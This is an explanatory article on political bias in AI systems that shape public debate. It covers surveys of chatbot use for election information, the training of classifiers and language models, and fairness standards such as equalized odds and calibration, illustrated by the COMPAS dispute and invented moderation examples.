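# Algorithmic fairness and political bias in AI systems that shape public debate

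## How AI systems shape political debate, and what bias means

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat individuals and groups justly. Researchers developed most of its vocabulary by studying decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. The field now also covers politics, because software determines much of what people read about parties, candidates and public issues. American conservatives have accused social media companies of suppressing their posts, and chatbot developers of building in left-wing views. People on the left have accused the same companies of rewarding right-wing outrage, and have accused some owners of tuning systems to their own politics. Small parties object that the systems leave them out altogether. Each complaint combines a factual claim, that a system treats the sides differently, with a moral claim,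 that it should not. The factual claim is often hard to establish, and the moral claim is harder, because people who agree on every number can still disagree about which numbers a fair system would produce.

### Four kinds of system

Feeds such as the home pages of X, Facebook and TikTok have far more posts to show than anyone will read, so software ranks them. It scores each post, usually by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, share or linger, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Ranking doesn't delete the low-scoring posts, but few users scroll far enough to see them.

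A moderation classifier estimates the probability that a post breaks a rule, such as a ban on hate speech or on false claims about polling dates. The company picks a threshold. When a post scores above it, the company may delete the post, attach a warning, rank it lower in the feed or send it to a human reviewer.

A search summary, the AI-written paragraph above the ordinary links, selects sources. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes 151,872 answers to voters' questions from seven AI tools, including Google's search summaries. The answers contained 1,571,181 citations, or about ten each. The selection can go against what election officials would want. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to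 their state's official election site less than half the time. A local newspaper may serve a voter just as well, so this finding is not evidence of political bias, but it does show how much depends on which sources the AI selects.

A chatbot composes an answer from scratch. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes an hours-long session in which Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, went through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. On immigration, the reply listed several border measures that Senator Shelley Moore Capito had supported. It gave almost nothing for her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, on the ground that less of her detailed thinking was public and that generic Democratic positions would have been a guess. It is unclear whether this was even-handed, since Johnson learned much more about one candidate, but giving similar detail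 about the other would have meant making something up. Unlike ranking a feed, composing an answer raises this question in nearly every sentence.

Real products mix the four. A feed's ranking often draws on a classifier's scores, and many chatbots search the web before they answer.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Published estimates of how many US adults get election information from chatbots range from 8% to 40%. The 8% comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, which Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. The 40% comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, two American civic organisations. Princeton researchers compared the two figures in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the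 election?* (2026) and attributed the gap to how the question is asked.

The share of people who report using chatbots for political information can vary with how a survey asks, including which subject it asks about. Pew asked about the 2026 elections, while Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, asked about politics in general. About 56% of Verasight's respondents said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves about 44% who did so at least occasionally. Someone who asks ChatGPT what a tariff is would count as a user in Verasight's poll but probably not in Pew's.

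Estimates also depend on how often people must use chatbots for news to be counted. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 3% of US adults got news from chatbots often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never. The total is 15% if it includes only those who answered "often" or "sometimes", and 35% if it also includes "rarely". Much of the use in the broader counts is infrequent. Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*, from September 2025, found that 47% of adults used the models for this purpose at least occasionally, but about three in ten of those did so less than once a month.

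More people seem to report using chatbots for news when "rarely" is one of the possible answers. In February 2026, Pew asked adults a yes-or-no question about whether they used chatbots to get news, and 13% said yes (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). In 2025, 25% had reported at least rare use on a graded scale. Growth in use cannot explain why the earlier figure is higher, so the form of the question must account for much of the difference.

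The percentage also depends on which group is being measured. Pew's 8% of adults equals 15% of chatbot users, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news site's account of the same survey. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) also reported 15%, but that was a share of registered voters in May, and it counted people who planned to consult a chatbot.

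The 40% figure is close to Verasight's 44% and most likely reflects a broad question. If so, roughly two in five American adults have asked a chatbot some political question, while fewer than one in ten were using one to prepare for the midterms. Midterm use was more common among adults under 50 (11%) than among older adults (4%). Most of these users wanted to learn candidates' positions or check something they had heard. Forty percent of them, about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for.

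Usage logs count questions instead of people. In an analysis reported in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that political questions made up between 5% and 18% of the queries in datasets from Grok (the chatbot on X) and ChatGPT. Users asked for facts much more often than for judgements. The ChatGPT conversations came from people who donated them, so they may not represent users at large.

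All of these figures leave out the AI summaries at the top of search results, which probably reach more people than any chatbot. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 60% of adults said they read these summaries, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. Few of these people will have set out to consult an AI system about politics.

### How the systems are made

To build a classifier, human labellers read a large number of posts and mark each one as breaking the rule or not. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores come close to those marks, and the developer checks the result on labelled posts held back from training. The classifier therefore learns to imitate the labellers. If they read one party's slogans less charitably than the other's, the scores will reflect that habit on millions of posts no labeller ever saw. Checking the scores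 against more marks from the same labellers will not expose the problem.

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and search summaries, is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing. It picks up grammar, facts and many ways of arguing about politics, but it still continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers and then on people's judgements of which answers are better. They often use a reward model, a second model that learns to predict those judgements.

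Deployment, when the finished model goes into a product, can also affect its answers. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see. It might tell the chatbot to avoid endorsing candidates. Web search adds current pages to the material the model uses to write its answer. Memory carries details from earlier conversations into later ones, so a remark about one's job can affect an answer about taxes weeks later. The Algorithms+Elections Project researchers complain that most audits miss these effects because auditors send their questions through a programming interface instead of the product people use. They note that a model often has access to a user's full name and general location even with memory switched off. In their own audit, run inside real accounts, memory moved answers slightly toward the user's party.

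### Counting errors

Arguments about fair moderation depend on a few ratios, which one invented example can define. Party A's supporters write 1,000 posts, 400 of which break a rule. A classifier catches 320 of these and wrongly flags 60 of the other 600.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Keeps to the rule | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

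- The base rate is the share of posts that truly break the rule: 400 / 1,000 = 40%.
- The detection rate is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier catches: 320 / 400 = 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent posts that it wrongly flags: 60 / 600 = 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that it rightly flagged: 320 / 380, or about 84%.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 60 mistakes. The false positive rate is the risk that the classifier will flag an innocent post, which matters to a supporter of Party A who follows the rules. That risk is 10%. A moderator looking at a flagged post needs the precision, which is the 84% chance that the flag is right. A critic can therefore say that 16% of the flags were wrong while the company says that it flagged only 10% of innocent posts, and both are correct.

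The four quantities are tied together. Write *p* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

which here gives 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06), the same 84%. Now keep the detection and false positive rates where they are, but let only 10% of the posts break the rule. Precision drops to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, and more than half the flags are mistakes. The classifier is no worse at telling the two kinds of post apart; there are simply fewer guilty posts to find and more innocent ones to trip over.

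All of these numbers depend on an earlier decision about which 400 posts broke the rule. That decision is mostly uncontroversial for spam, but for "hateful" or "misleading" political speech it may be what the parties disagree about. If they dispute the initial count, no calculation based on it can resolve the disagreement.

### A tilt and an unfair tilt

In statistics, a bias is a systematic departure from some reference value, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos heavy. The word carries no blame in this sense, but in political argument it is an accusation. People switch between the two senses in many disputes, so two terms are useful. A system's political lean is the direction in which its outputs tilt, whether or not the tilt is unfair. Political bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats parties, viewpoints or their supporters that is unfair by some stated standard.

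Suppose the classifier flags 38% of posts by Party A's supporters, as above, and 19% of posts by Party B's. The tilt against A is plain. It is political bias if the standard demands equal flagging. If the standard demands only accuracy, and B's supporters broke the rule about half as often, it may not be. (Party A might also say that whoever wrote the rule had A's supporters in mind, which is a separate complaint and sometimes a better one.)

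Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum made much the same distinction in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), an early analysis that researchers still use. They call a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. By this definition, a credit program is biased if it marks down applicants with ethnic surnames, but not if it turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills.

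They also sorted bias by origin. Preexisting bias exists in society or in the designers' attitudes before anyone writes the software. Technical bias comes from design constraints and choices. One of their examples is the airline reservation screen, which could show travel agents only a few flights at a time. Airlines that the sorting rule kept putting on later screens lost bookings. A feed has the same problem with political posts. Emergent bias appears only once the software is in use, when society changes or when the users differ from those the designers had in mind.

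For the systems described here, the three kinds of bias correspond roughly to data, design and use. Labellers who dislike one party's slogans put preexisting bias into a classifier's training data. A ranking formula that favours posts that draw replies may produce technical bias if one side's posts draw more. A classifier trained before an election may show emergent bias by misreading a slogan that one party adopts during the campaign. However, a developer's own politics can enter through a system prompt, with no data involved, and the human judgements used in post-training belong to both data and design. The division is most useful for choosing repairs, since new labels will not fix a bad ranking formula.

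Knowing where a political tilt comes from does not settle whether it is unfair, and there are five main views on that question. The first is that a fair system flags, shows or wrongly penalises each party's supporters at the same rate. The second is that a fair system applies one rule equally well to everyone, even if one side ends up with more flags. The third, applied mostly to chatbots, is that a system should treat requests the same way if they differ only in the political side they come from or concern. The fourth is that a system's answers should reflect the range of opinion among the public it serves. The fifth is that no pattern of outputs can make a system fair by itself, because fairness depends on who controls the system and whether the people subject to it can challenge its decisions or go elsewhere.

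## The case for equal rates across political groups

Proponents of group fairness judge a system by its effects on whole groups of people. They argue that when a system burdens one side's supporters more than the other's, the operator owes an explanation, whatever the designers intended. A user whose innocent post is removed loses the same thing whether the cause was malice or a shortage of training examples.

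Meta's moderation of Facebook and Instagram during the May 2021 fighting between Israel and Hamas shows how such a burden can arise without anyone planning it. A 2022 review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that the company wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew, relative to the number of users, and missed more violations in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before. BSR also suspected that the Arabic classifiers made more errors on Palestinian dialect, and that some posts went to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Language only roughly indicates which side a user is on in that conflict, and Israeli accounts lost posts by mistake too. In response, Meta launched a system in November 2024 that sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect.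 In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) said it expects fewer errors but gave no figures.

### Which rates should be equal

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two standards to replace an older one, demographic parity. In the formulas for all three, *G* is the party that a post's author supports. *Y* is 1 if the post really breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, *Ŷ* is 1 if the classifier flags it, and the bar means "given".

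- Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each party's posts: Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B).
- Equalized odds requires the same detection rate and the same false positive rate for each party: Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for both *y* = 1 and *y* = 0.
- Equality of opportunity keeps only the half of equalized odds that protects people who deserve the good outcome. In lending, these are the people who would repay. In moderation, the good outcome is that an innocent post stays up, so the equation has to hold only for *y* = 0, and the parties need only have equal false positive rates.

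In the invented example, a full set of counts for Party B now replaces the 19% assumed earlier. B's supporters also write 1,000 posts, but only 200 break the rule. The classifier judges both parties' posts equally well.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (80%) | 320 | 160 |
| Innocent posts | 600 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged (10%) | 60 | 80 |
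| All flags, as a share of 1,000 posts | 38% | 24% |
| Precision | 84% | 67% |

Equalized odds and equality of opportunity both hold, but demographic parity fails by 14 points. A better classifier wouldn't help, since a perfect one would flag 40% of A's posts and 20% of B's. Bringing A down to 24% would mean leaving up at least 160 posts that break the rule, and bringing B up to 38% would mean flagging at least 180 that don't. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it can rule out even a perfect predictor. They also point out that it guarantees little, since a platform could satisfy it by flagging real violations on one side and picking posts at random on the other.

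(The precision row is a problem for equalized odds. When base rates differ, a classifier can equalise both the error rates and the meaning of a flag only in very restrictive cases, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) restates the result, and the rival view of fairness starts from there.)

The two standards can also give opposite results on real comments. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, studied 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos, counting a comment as moderated if it disappeared between January and June 2018. Comments under right-leaning videos disappeared more often, which violates demographic parity. But the researchers found no significant difference between left and right after matching comments on features that might justify removal, including swearing, the video's dislikes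 and how extreme its publisher was.

They call this second test equalized odds, but it is looser than the definition above because nobody had established which comments broke a rule. The result depends on accepting the matched features as legitimate grounds. Swearing probably is one, but dislikes are more doubtful because a crowd of political opponents could produce them.

This difficulty is also the best argument for demographic parity, which doesn't require anyone to know which posts break the rule. Equalized odds takes the labels, *Y*, as given, so it inherits any partisan bias in them. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave language models left-wing or right-wing personas and had them identify hate speech. In two of the models, the personas were more sensitive to hate aimed at their own side. In a third, smaller model, left-wing personas flagged more regardless of the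 target. But demographic parity assumes that both sides break the rule equally often, which may be just as wrong as partisan labels.

Missed violations are harder to count than wrongful removals. BSR found that Meta had no specific measure of them, and that no data existed to determine the right rates of enforcement in Israel and Palestine. Meta has since dropped a recommendation to track how common attacks on particular groups are, citing limited resources. Without counts of missed violations, outsiders can't check the half of equalized odds that requires violations to be detected at equal rates across groups.

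Hardt and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can produce the same statistics on party, truth and score even if one uses party membership itself as a cue and the other uses relevant evidence that happens to be more common on one side. No test built on those statistics can tell the two apart. They therefore treat unequal rates as a reason to investigate, but don't treat equal rates as proof of fairness. Many people who complain of political bias assume that unequal rates show more than this, but a reason to investigate is enough to support the demand for an explanation.

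### Different thresholds for different parties

A company that finds a gap can often close it without retraining the classifier, by setting a separate threshold for each party. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.70 the classifier flags 15% of innocent posts by A's supporters and 10% of those by B's. Raising A's threshold to 0.75 might lower A's rate to 10%, which would satisfy equality of opportunity.

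The classifier will now also miss more of A's real violations. If its detection rate for A falls to 70% while B's stays at 80%, it still fails equalized odds. If nobody can make the classifier better at judging A's posts, the only way to equalise the rates is to make it worse at judging B's. Hardt and colleagues do this with two thresholds per group. The system flags every post above the higher threshold and none below the lower one, and decides the rest by a weighted coin toss. Every group then gets the accuracy of the group that the classifier judges worst. A platform would probably struggle to explain the coin toss to a user whose post it had removed.

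Hardt and colleagues calculated how much profit a lender would make under each standard, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, grouped by race. With a single threshold for everyone, the lender would make 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, compared with 92.8% under equality of opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

They argue that the lender ought to bear this cost, because a lender can pay for better data and better predictions, while an applicant can do nothing about an inaccurate prediction. The argument is weaker for moderation. If a platform raises Party A's threshold, it leaves up more of the threats and slurs that A's supporters write, and much of the harm falls on the people who receive them. No comparable figures exist for political moderation, so it is unclear whether the loss would be nearer 7% or 30%.

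### Sharing attention in a ranked list

A feed can rank one side's posts low without removing any, so error rates miss much of what ranking does. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) proposed measuring each item's exposure, which is the attention at each position multiplied by the item's chance of appearing there, summed over all positions. They assume that attention falls with position *j* as 1/log(1 + *j*). With base-2 logarithms, the first position gets 1 unit of attention, the second 0.63, the third 0.50 and the sixth 0.36. A company can instead measure attention through eye-tracking or experiments that swap items, as *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) describes.

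Their main example is a list of six job applicants, but six political posts would work the same way. Three posts from one side have an 80%, 79% and 78% chance of interesting a reader. Three from the other side have a 77%, 76% and 75% chance. Ranking them in that order gives the first side an average exposure of 0.71 and the second 0.39. A difference of three points in relevance has cost the second side about 45% of the exposure that the first side gets. (Singh and Joachims say 30%, which is roughly the gap between the two averages.)

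A ranking system can share exposure more fairly in two obvious ways. One gives both sides the same average exposure, which is demographic parity again. The other gives exposure in proportion to merit, meaning average relevance, so the first side would get about 4% more than the second instead of 82% more. Either way, the system calculates how often each post should appear in each position and draws an order at random to match, instead of showing one fixed order.

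Equal exposure makes a ranking only slightly less useful when the two sides' posts are about equally relevant. In a near-copy of the example, a standard measure of usefulness to the reader fell only from 3.82 to 3.80. But equal exposure takes no account of relevance, so it would require the same mixture even if the second side's posts had a 3% chance or less of interesting anyone, and roughly every second item would be useless. In a sample of 25 news articles from two sources, the ordinary ranking put the second source's best article fifth. That ranking was already almost fair by the merit standard, but equal exposure moved the article to first or second place.

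Merit is hard to define in politics because relevance here means appeal to the system's users. *Cross-Partisan Discussions on YouTube* (2021) reports that under left-leaning videos, conservatives wrote 20.5% of the comments in first place and 22.8% of those in twentieth. The gap is small, and one possible cause is that users upvote comments from their own side. Anyone who counts upvotes as merit will see nothing wrong with it. *ACROCPoLis* (2023) raises the same doubt about an audit that found a larger share of left-leaning content in YouTube's top three search results than among the available videos, since it is debatable whether this tilt was unfair if viewers' choices caused it. Measurements of how far feeds amplify each side have the same problem, because someone has to decide what an unamplified feed would have shown.

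### Parties that language models predict badly

When a language model writes or translates text, there are no flags or rankings to compare, so applying group fairness takes a different measure. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text *t* of *L* tokens (words or pieces of words), to which the model assigns probability *P*(*t*),

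perplexity = 2^(−(1/*L*) log₂ *P*(*t*))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lerner and Yvon propose that a fair model should predict every party's texts equally well.

Researchers tested ten models on party programmes and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. Five were base models, which had only been pretrained, and five were post-trained versions of the same models. For each model, the researchers ranked five party families in each of ten languages by how well the model predicted their programmes, adjusting for length. First place earned 4 points and last place earned 0. A model that favoured no family would give each an average of 2.0. Social democrats averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalist and radical right parties between 0.4 and 0.8.

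Conservative parties scored 2.4 to 3.1, above the socialist and other left parties at 1.5 to 2.2, so the pattern is not simply a tilt to the left. In speeches from the European Parliament, the models did best on the two big mainstream groups, centre-left and centre-right, and worse on the Greens, the liberals and the radical left. Group size doesn't fully explain these differences, because the models did nearly as well on a small Eurosceptic group on the right.

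Poor prediction seems to have practical consequences. Across the eight groupings in the European Parliament, the models that Lerner and Yvon tested tended to produce worse translations for the groupings whose speeches were harder to predict. The rank correlations between prediction difficulty and translation quality ran from −0.26 to −0.88, where −1 is a perfect inverse match. Eight groupings is a small sample, but the correlation was negative for every model. Machine translation may therefore give citizens a clumsier version of a radical party's speech than of a mainstream one.

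Equal perplexity is still a questionable standard, for much the same reason as demographic parity. Some parties may use more stock phrases than others, and even a perfect model of language would predict those phrases better than unusual ones. Predicting a party's language also doesn't imply agreement, since a model can predict slogans accurately and still argue against them. The translation gap is stronger evidence of unfairness, because the model translates worse for some parties than for others. The findings also come from formal texts and from models with at most 70 billion parameters, though the pattern barely changed between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama.

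### Whether political groups deserve this protection

Researchers developed these standards mainly for groups such as races and sexes. Political affiliation seems different because people choose it and can change it, and because it comes with beliefs that may be false or harmful. A platform does nothing wrong by treating liars worse than honest people, even if most of the liars vote the same way.

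Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, answers part of this. One reply is that people don't fully choose their politics, since evidence suggests biology partly shapes them. This reply is weak, because a partly inherited opinion can still be false. Peters's hiring examples make a better case. A program might learn to mark down conservatives because few work in Silicon Valley, or Marxists because few are professors. That would wrong qualified applicants, whether or not they chose their politics, because their politics have no bearing on the job.

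Peters also argues that political bias is in some ways harder to control than bias by race or sex. Democracies have strong norms against racism and sexism, but they tolerate hostility between parties, which spreads into decisions unrelated to politics. In one American experiment that Peters cites, most participants awarded a scholarship to the student who shared their party, even when the other student had higher grades. People with this bias label training data, and they may not notice it or regard it as a fault. Software has also made political views harder to hide. One program could tell a liberal's face from a conservative's in 72% of pairs, while people managed 55%.

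Peters expressly excludes content filtering and moderation, and the argument doesn't fully apply to them, because a job applicant's politics are irrelevant to the job but a moderator has to judge what a post says. Purnell, in *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, notes that platforms in some cases moderated conservative claims more often, possibly because those claims relied more on low-rated sources. The sources were rated low even when only conservatives rated them, which makes partisan labelling a less likely explanation. Where one side's claims do rely more on such sources, flagging both sides at equal rates would mean being more lenient with that side's falsehoods.

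But none of this justifies removing a true and harmless post because its author sounds like people who break the rules. The author's party is as irrelevant to that decision as the job applicant's is to hiring. Peters's reasoning therefore supports equal false positive rates much better than equal flagging rates.

However, the threshold remedy brings back one of Peters's worries, because a platform that applies a different threshold to each party must know or guess which party every user supports. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) distinguishes this setting from one in which the system makes decisions without access to a person's group. In the second setting, the platform doesn't have to know or guess most users' party, but the developer still needs a sample of people whose politics are on record.

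## The case for accuracy and one rule for all

A platform can avoid guessing anyone's party by using one threshold for every post. People who defend this policy want a given score to mean the same thing for each party's supporters and to lead to the same decision. They don't consider it unfair in itself if one side then has more posts removed, or more removed by mistake.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive the single threshold from the costs and benefits of each decision. A simplified version for moderation needs three quantities. Let *r* be the probability that a post breaks the rule, *c* the harm of removing an innocent post, and *h* the harm of leaving up a post that breaks the rule. Removal does an average harm of (1 − *r*)*c*, and leaving the post up does an average harm of *rh*. The platform should therefore remove the post when *rh*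 is at least (1 − *r*)*c*, which is the same as

*r* ≥ *c* / (*c* + *h*)

If a wrongful removal is three times as harmful as a missed violation, the threshold for removing a post is a 75% chance that it breaks the rules. The formula doesn't include the author's party. A separate threshold for Party A would make sense only if wrongly removing its supporters' posts, or leaving up their violations, did more or less harm than the same mistake with other people's posts. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this can happen, and that the argument weakens when a decision has large effects on third parties. Removing posts before an election affects many people besides those who wrote them, so that exception may cover much political moderation.

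A single threshold is only as fair as the probabilities behind it. The usual test is calibration. With *S* for the score, and the other symbols as before, a classifier is calibrated between the parties if, for every score *s*,

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B)

A stricter version also requires this probability to equal the score, so that 70 of every 100 posts scored 70% break the rule, whichever party their authors support.

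### The COMPAS dispute

The debate over calibration and equal error rates began in 2016 with COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. The news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. It had also rated white defendants who did reoffend low-risk more often than black defendants who did.

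Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied to ProPublica that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both races. Other critics showed that the scores were calibrated.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed the records of 6,150 of the defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. In this sample, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova proved that, with base rates this far apart, an imperfect tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both races must have unequal error rates.

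### Why the error rates have to differ

The proof only rearranges the earlier formula for precision. In the usual abbreviations, PPV is precision, TPR the detection rate and FPR the false positive rate, and *p* is still the base rate. As shares of all posts, right flags make up *p* × TPR and wrong flags (1 − *p*) × FPR, so the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is

(1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − *p*) × FPR / (*p* × TPR)

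Multiplying both sides by *p* × TPR / (1 − *p*) gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same detection rate, the last two factors are equal for both. The first factor, the odds that a post breaks the rule, rises with the base rate, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

In the invented example, 40% of Party A's posts and 20% of Party B's break the rule. Equal error rates gave a precision of 84% for A and 67% for B. Suppose the company instead sets precision and detection at 80% for each party. The identity then gives a false positive rate of 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 13.3% for A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for B.

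| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts flagged | 320 of 400 | 160 of 200 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 80 of 600 | 40 of 800 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 5% |

A flag is now equally likely to be correct for either party, but an innocent post from A's side is more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged. The COMPAS figures follow the same pattern. The odds of reoffending were 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white ones. If precision and detection had been equal for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also detected a larger share of black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

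Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense.
- Innocent members of both groups receive the same average score.
- Members of both groups who do have the predicted property receive the same average score.

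All three conditions can hold together only when the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Even a system that almost satisfies all three must be close to one of these two cases.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short proof. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. Let *m* be the average score of innocent posts, and let *n* be the average amount by which rule-breaking posts fall short of a score of 1. Then *p*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *p*)*m* = *p*, which simplifies to

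*n* = *m*(1 − *p*)/*p*

The equation is *n* = 1.5*m* for Party A and *n* = 4*m* for Party B. If both parties have the same values, *m* and *n* must both be zero, so every innocent post scores 0 and every violation scores 1.

A system can equalise *m* alone and keep its scores calibrated, but the scores may become less useful. Suppose innocent posts average 0.2 in both parties. A's violations then average 0.7, but B's average 0.2, the same as B's innocent posts, so a moderator can't use the scores to tell which of B's posts are violations. Pleiss and colleagues show that no method of making the better-predicted group match the worse-predicted one is better than replacing some of its members' scores, chosen at random, with the group's average.

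The conflict is milder if the company wants calibrated scores but requires equal error rates only in the final decisions. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a single threshold can sometimes achieve both, including on the COMPAS data. The same is true of the equal-error classifier in the invented example. The company scores party A's flagged posts at 84% and its unflagged posts at 13%, and party B's at 67% and 5%. These scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 50% for both parties reproduces the equal error rates. However, precision still differs between the parties, and the scores no longer distinguish flagrant violations from borderline ones.

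### Allowing small gaps

Platforms don't need their rates to match exactly across groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) counted how many combinations of error rates and precision the identity permits, working in whole percentage points across a wide range of base rates. They found 3,640 combinations when the two groups had to match exactly and 199,314 when gaps of up to ten points were allowed. Even with a limit of five points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

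The violation rates of parties A and B differ by exactly 20 points, which makes the five-point limit only just achievable. With detection at 80% for both, A could have a precision of 85% and a false positive rate of 9.4%, while B has 80% and 5%. No gap is larger than five points, yet innocent posts from A's side are nearly twice as likely to be flagged. The limit is weaker still when violations are rare, as they are on most platforms. If 2% of A's posts and 1% of B's break the rule, and precision and detection are both 80%, the false positive rates are about 0.4% and 0.2%. An auditor who tolerates five-point gaps would see no problem, even though innocent posts from A's supporters would be twice as likely to be flagged.

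Bell and colleagues also tested 16 prediction tasks in five real datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes and American census data. They often found a selection of people that kept both error rates and precision close across groups. They found none for a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. Their program used the true outcomes to make its selections, so its successes proved that an acceptable selection existed, but not that a classifier could find one without those outcomes.

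### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The theorem shows that some fairness requirement has to be given up. Corbett-Davies and Goel think it should be equal error rates, because error rates are a poor measure of how a system treats anyone. A false positive rate is an average over all of a group's innocent posts, including many that no moderator would consider removing. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the 600 innocent posts by A's supporters. If they add 600 holiday photos and it flags none of them, the rate falls to 5%, although the classifier judges political posts exactly as before.

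They call this the problem of infra-marginality. A harsher standard for one side would show up at the margin, among posts close to the threshold, but error rates depend mostly on how many posts each side has far above or below it. In the table above, a flagged post has an 80% chance of breaking the rule whichever party it comes from. Party A has more mistaken removals mainly because it has 400 flagged posts and Party B has 200.

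Forcing false positive rates to match across races can also make decisions worse. Using predictions of violent crime in the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel supposed that a court should detain anyone with a risk of at least 25%. The least harmful way to equalise the rates was to detain white defendants at a threshold of 17% and black defendants at 31%. The court would then release some black defendants who were more dangerous than white defendants it detained, and the victims would often come from the released defendants' own communities.

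In another test they kept the 25% threshold but made the scores for black defendants less precise by ignoring information that separated low risks from high ones. The false positive rates became equal only when these scores were barely better than chance. This counts against the hope of Hardt and colleagues that equal error rates would push companies towards better data, since a company could also comply by predicting worse. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), the later version of the paper, puts less weight on any single rule and more on comparing the consequences of each policy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that their objections also apply when the rates need to match only approximately.

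The philosopher Brian Hedden argues for a similar conclusion with a thought experiment in which a plainly fair procedure has unequal error rates. If such a procedure is possible, fairness does not always require equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) give a similar everyday example in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20% for each of ten days in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that the forecast gave a much higher chance of rain for its two sunny days than for the second city's sunny days. But nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, and the forecasts were as accurate as they could be.

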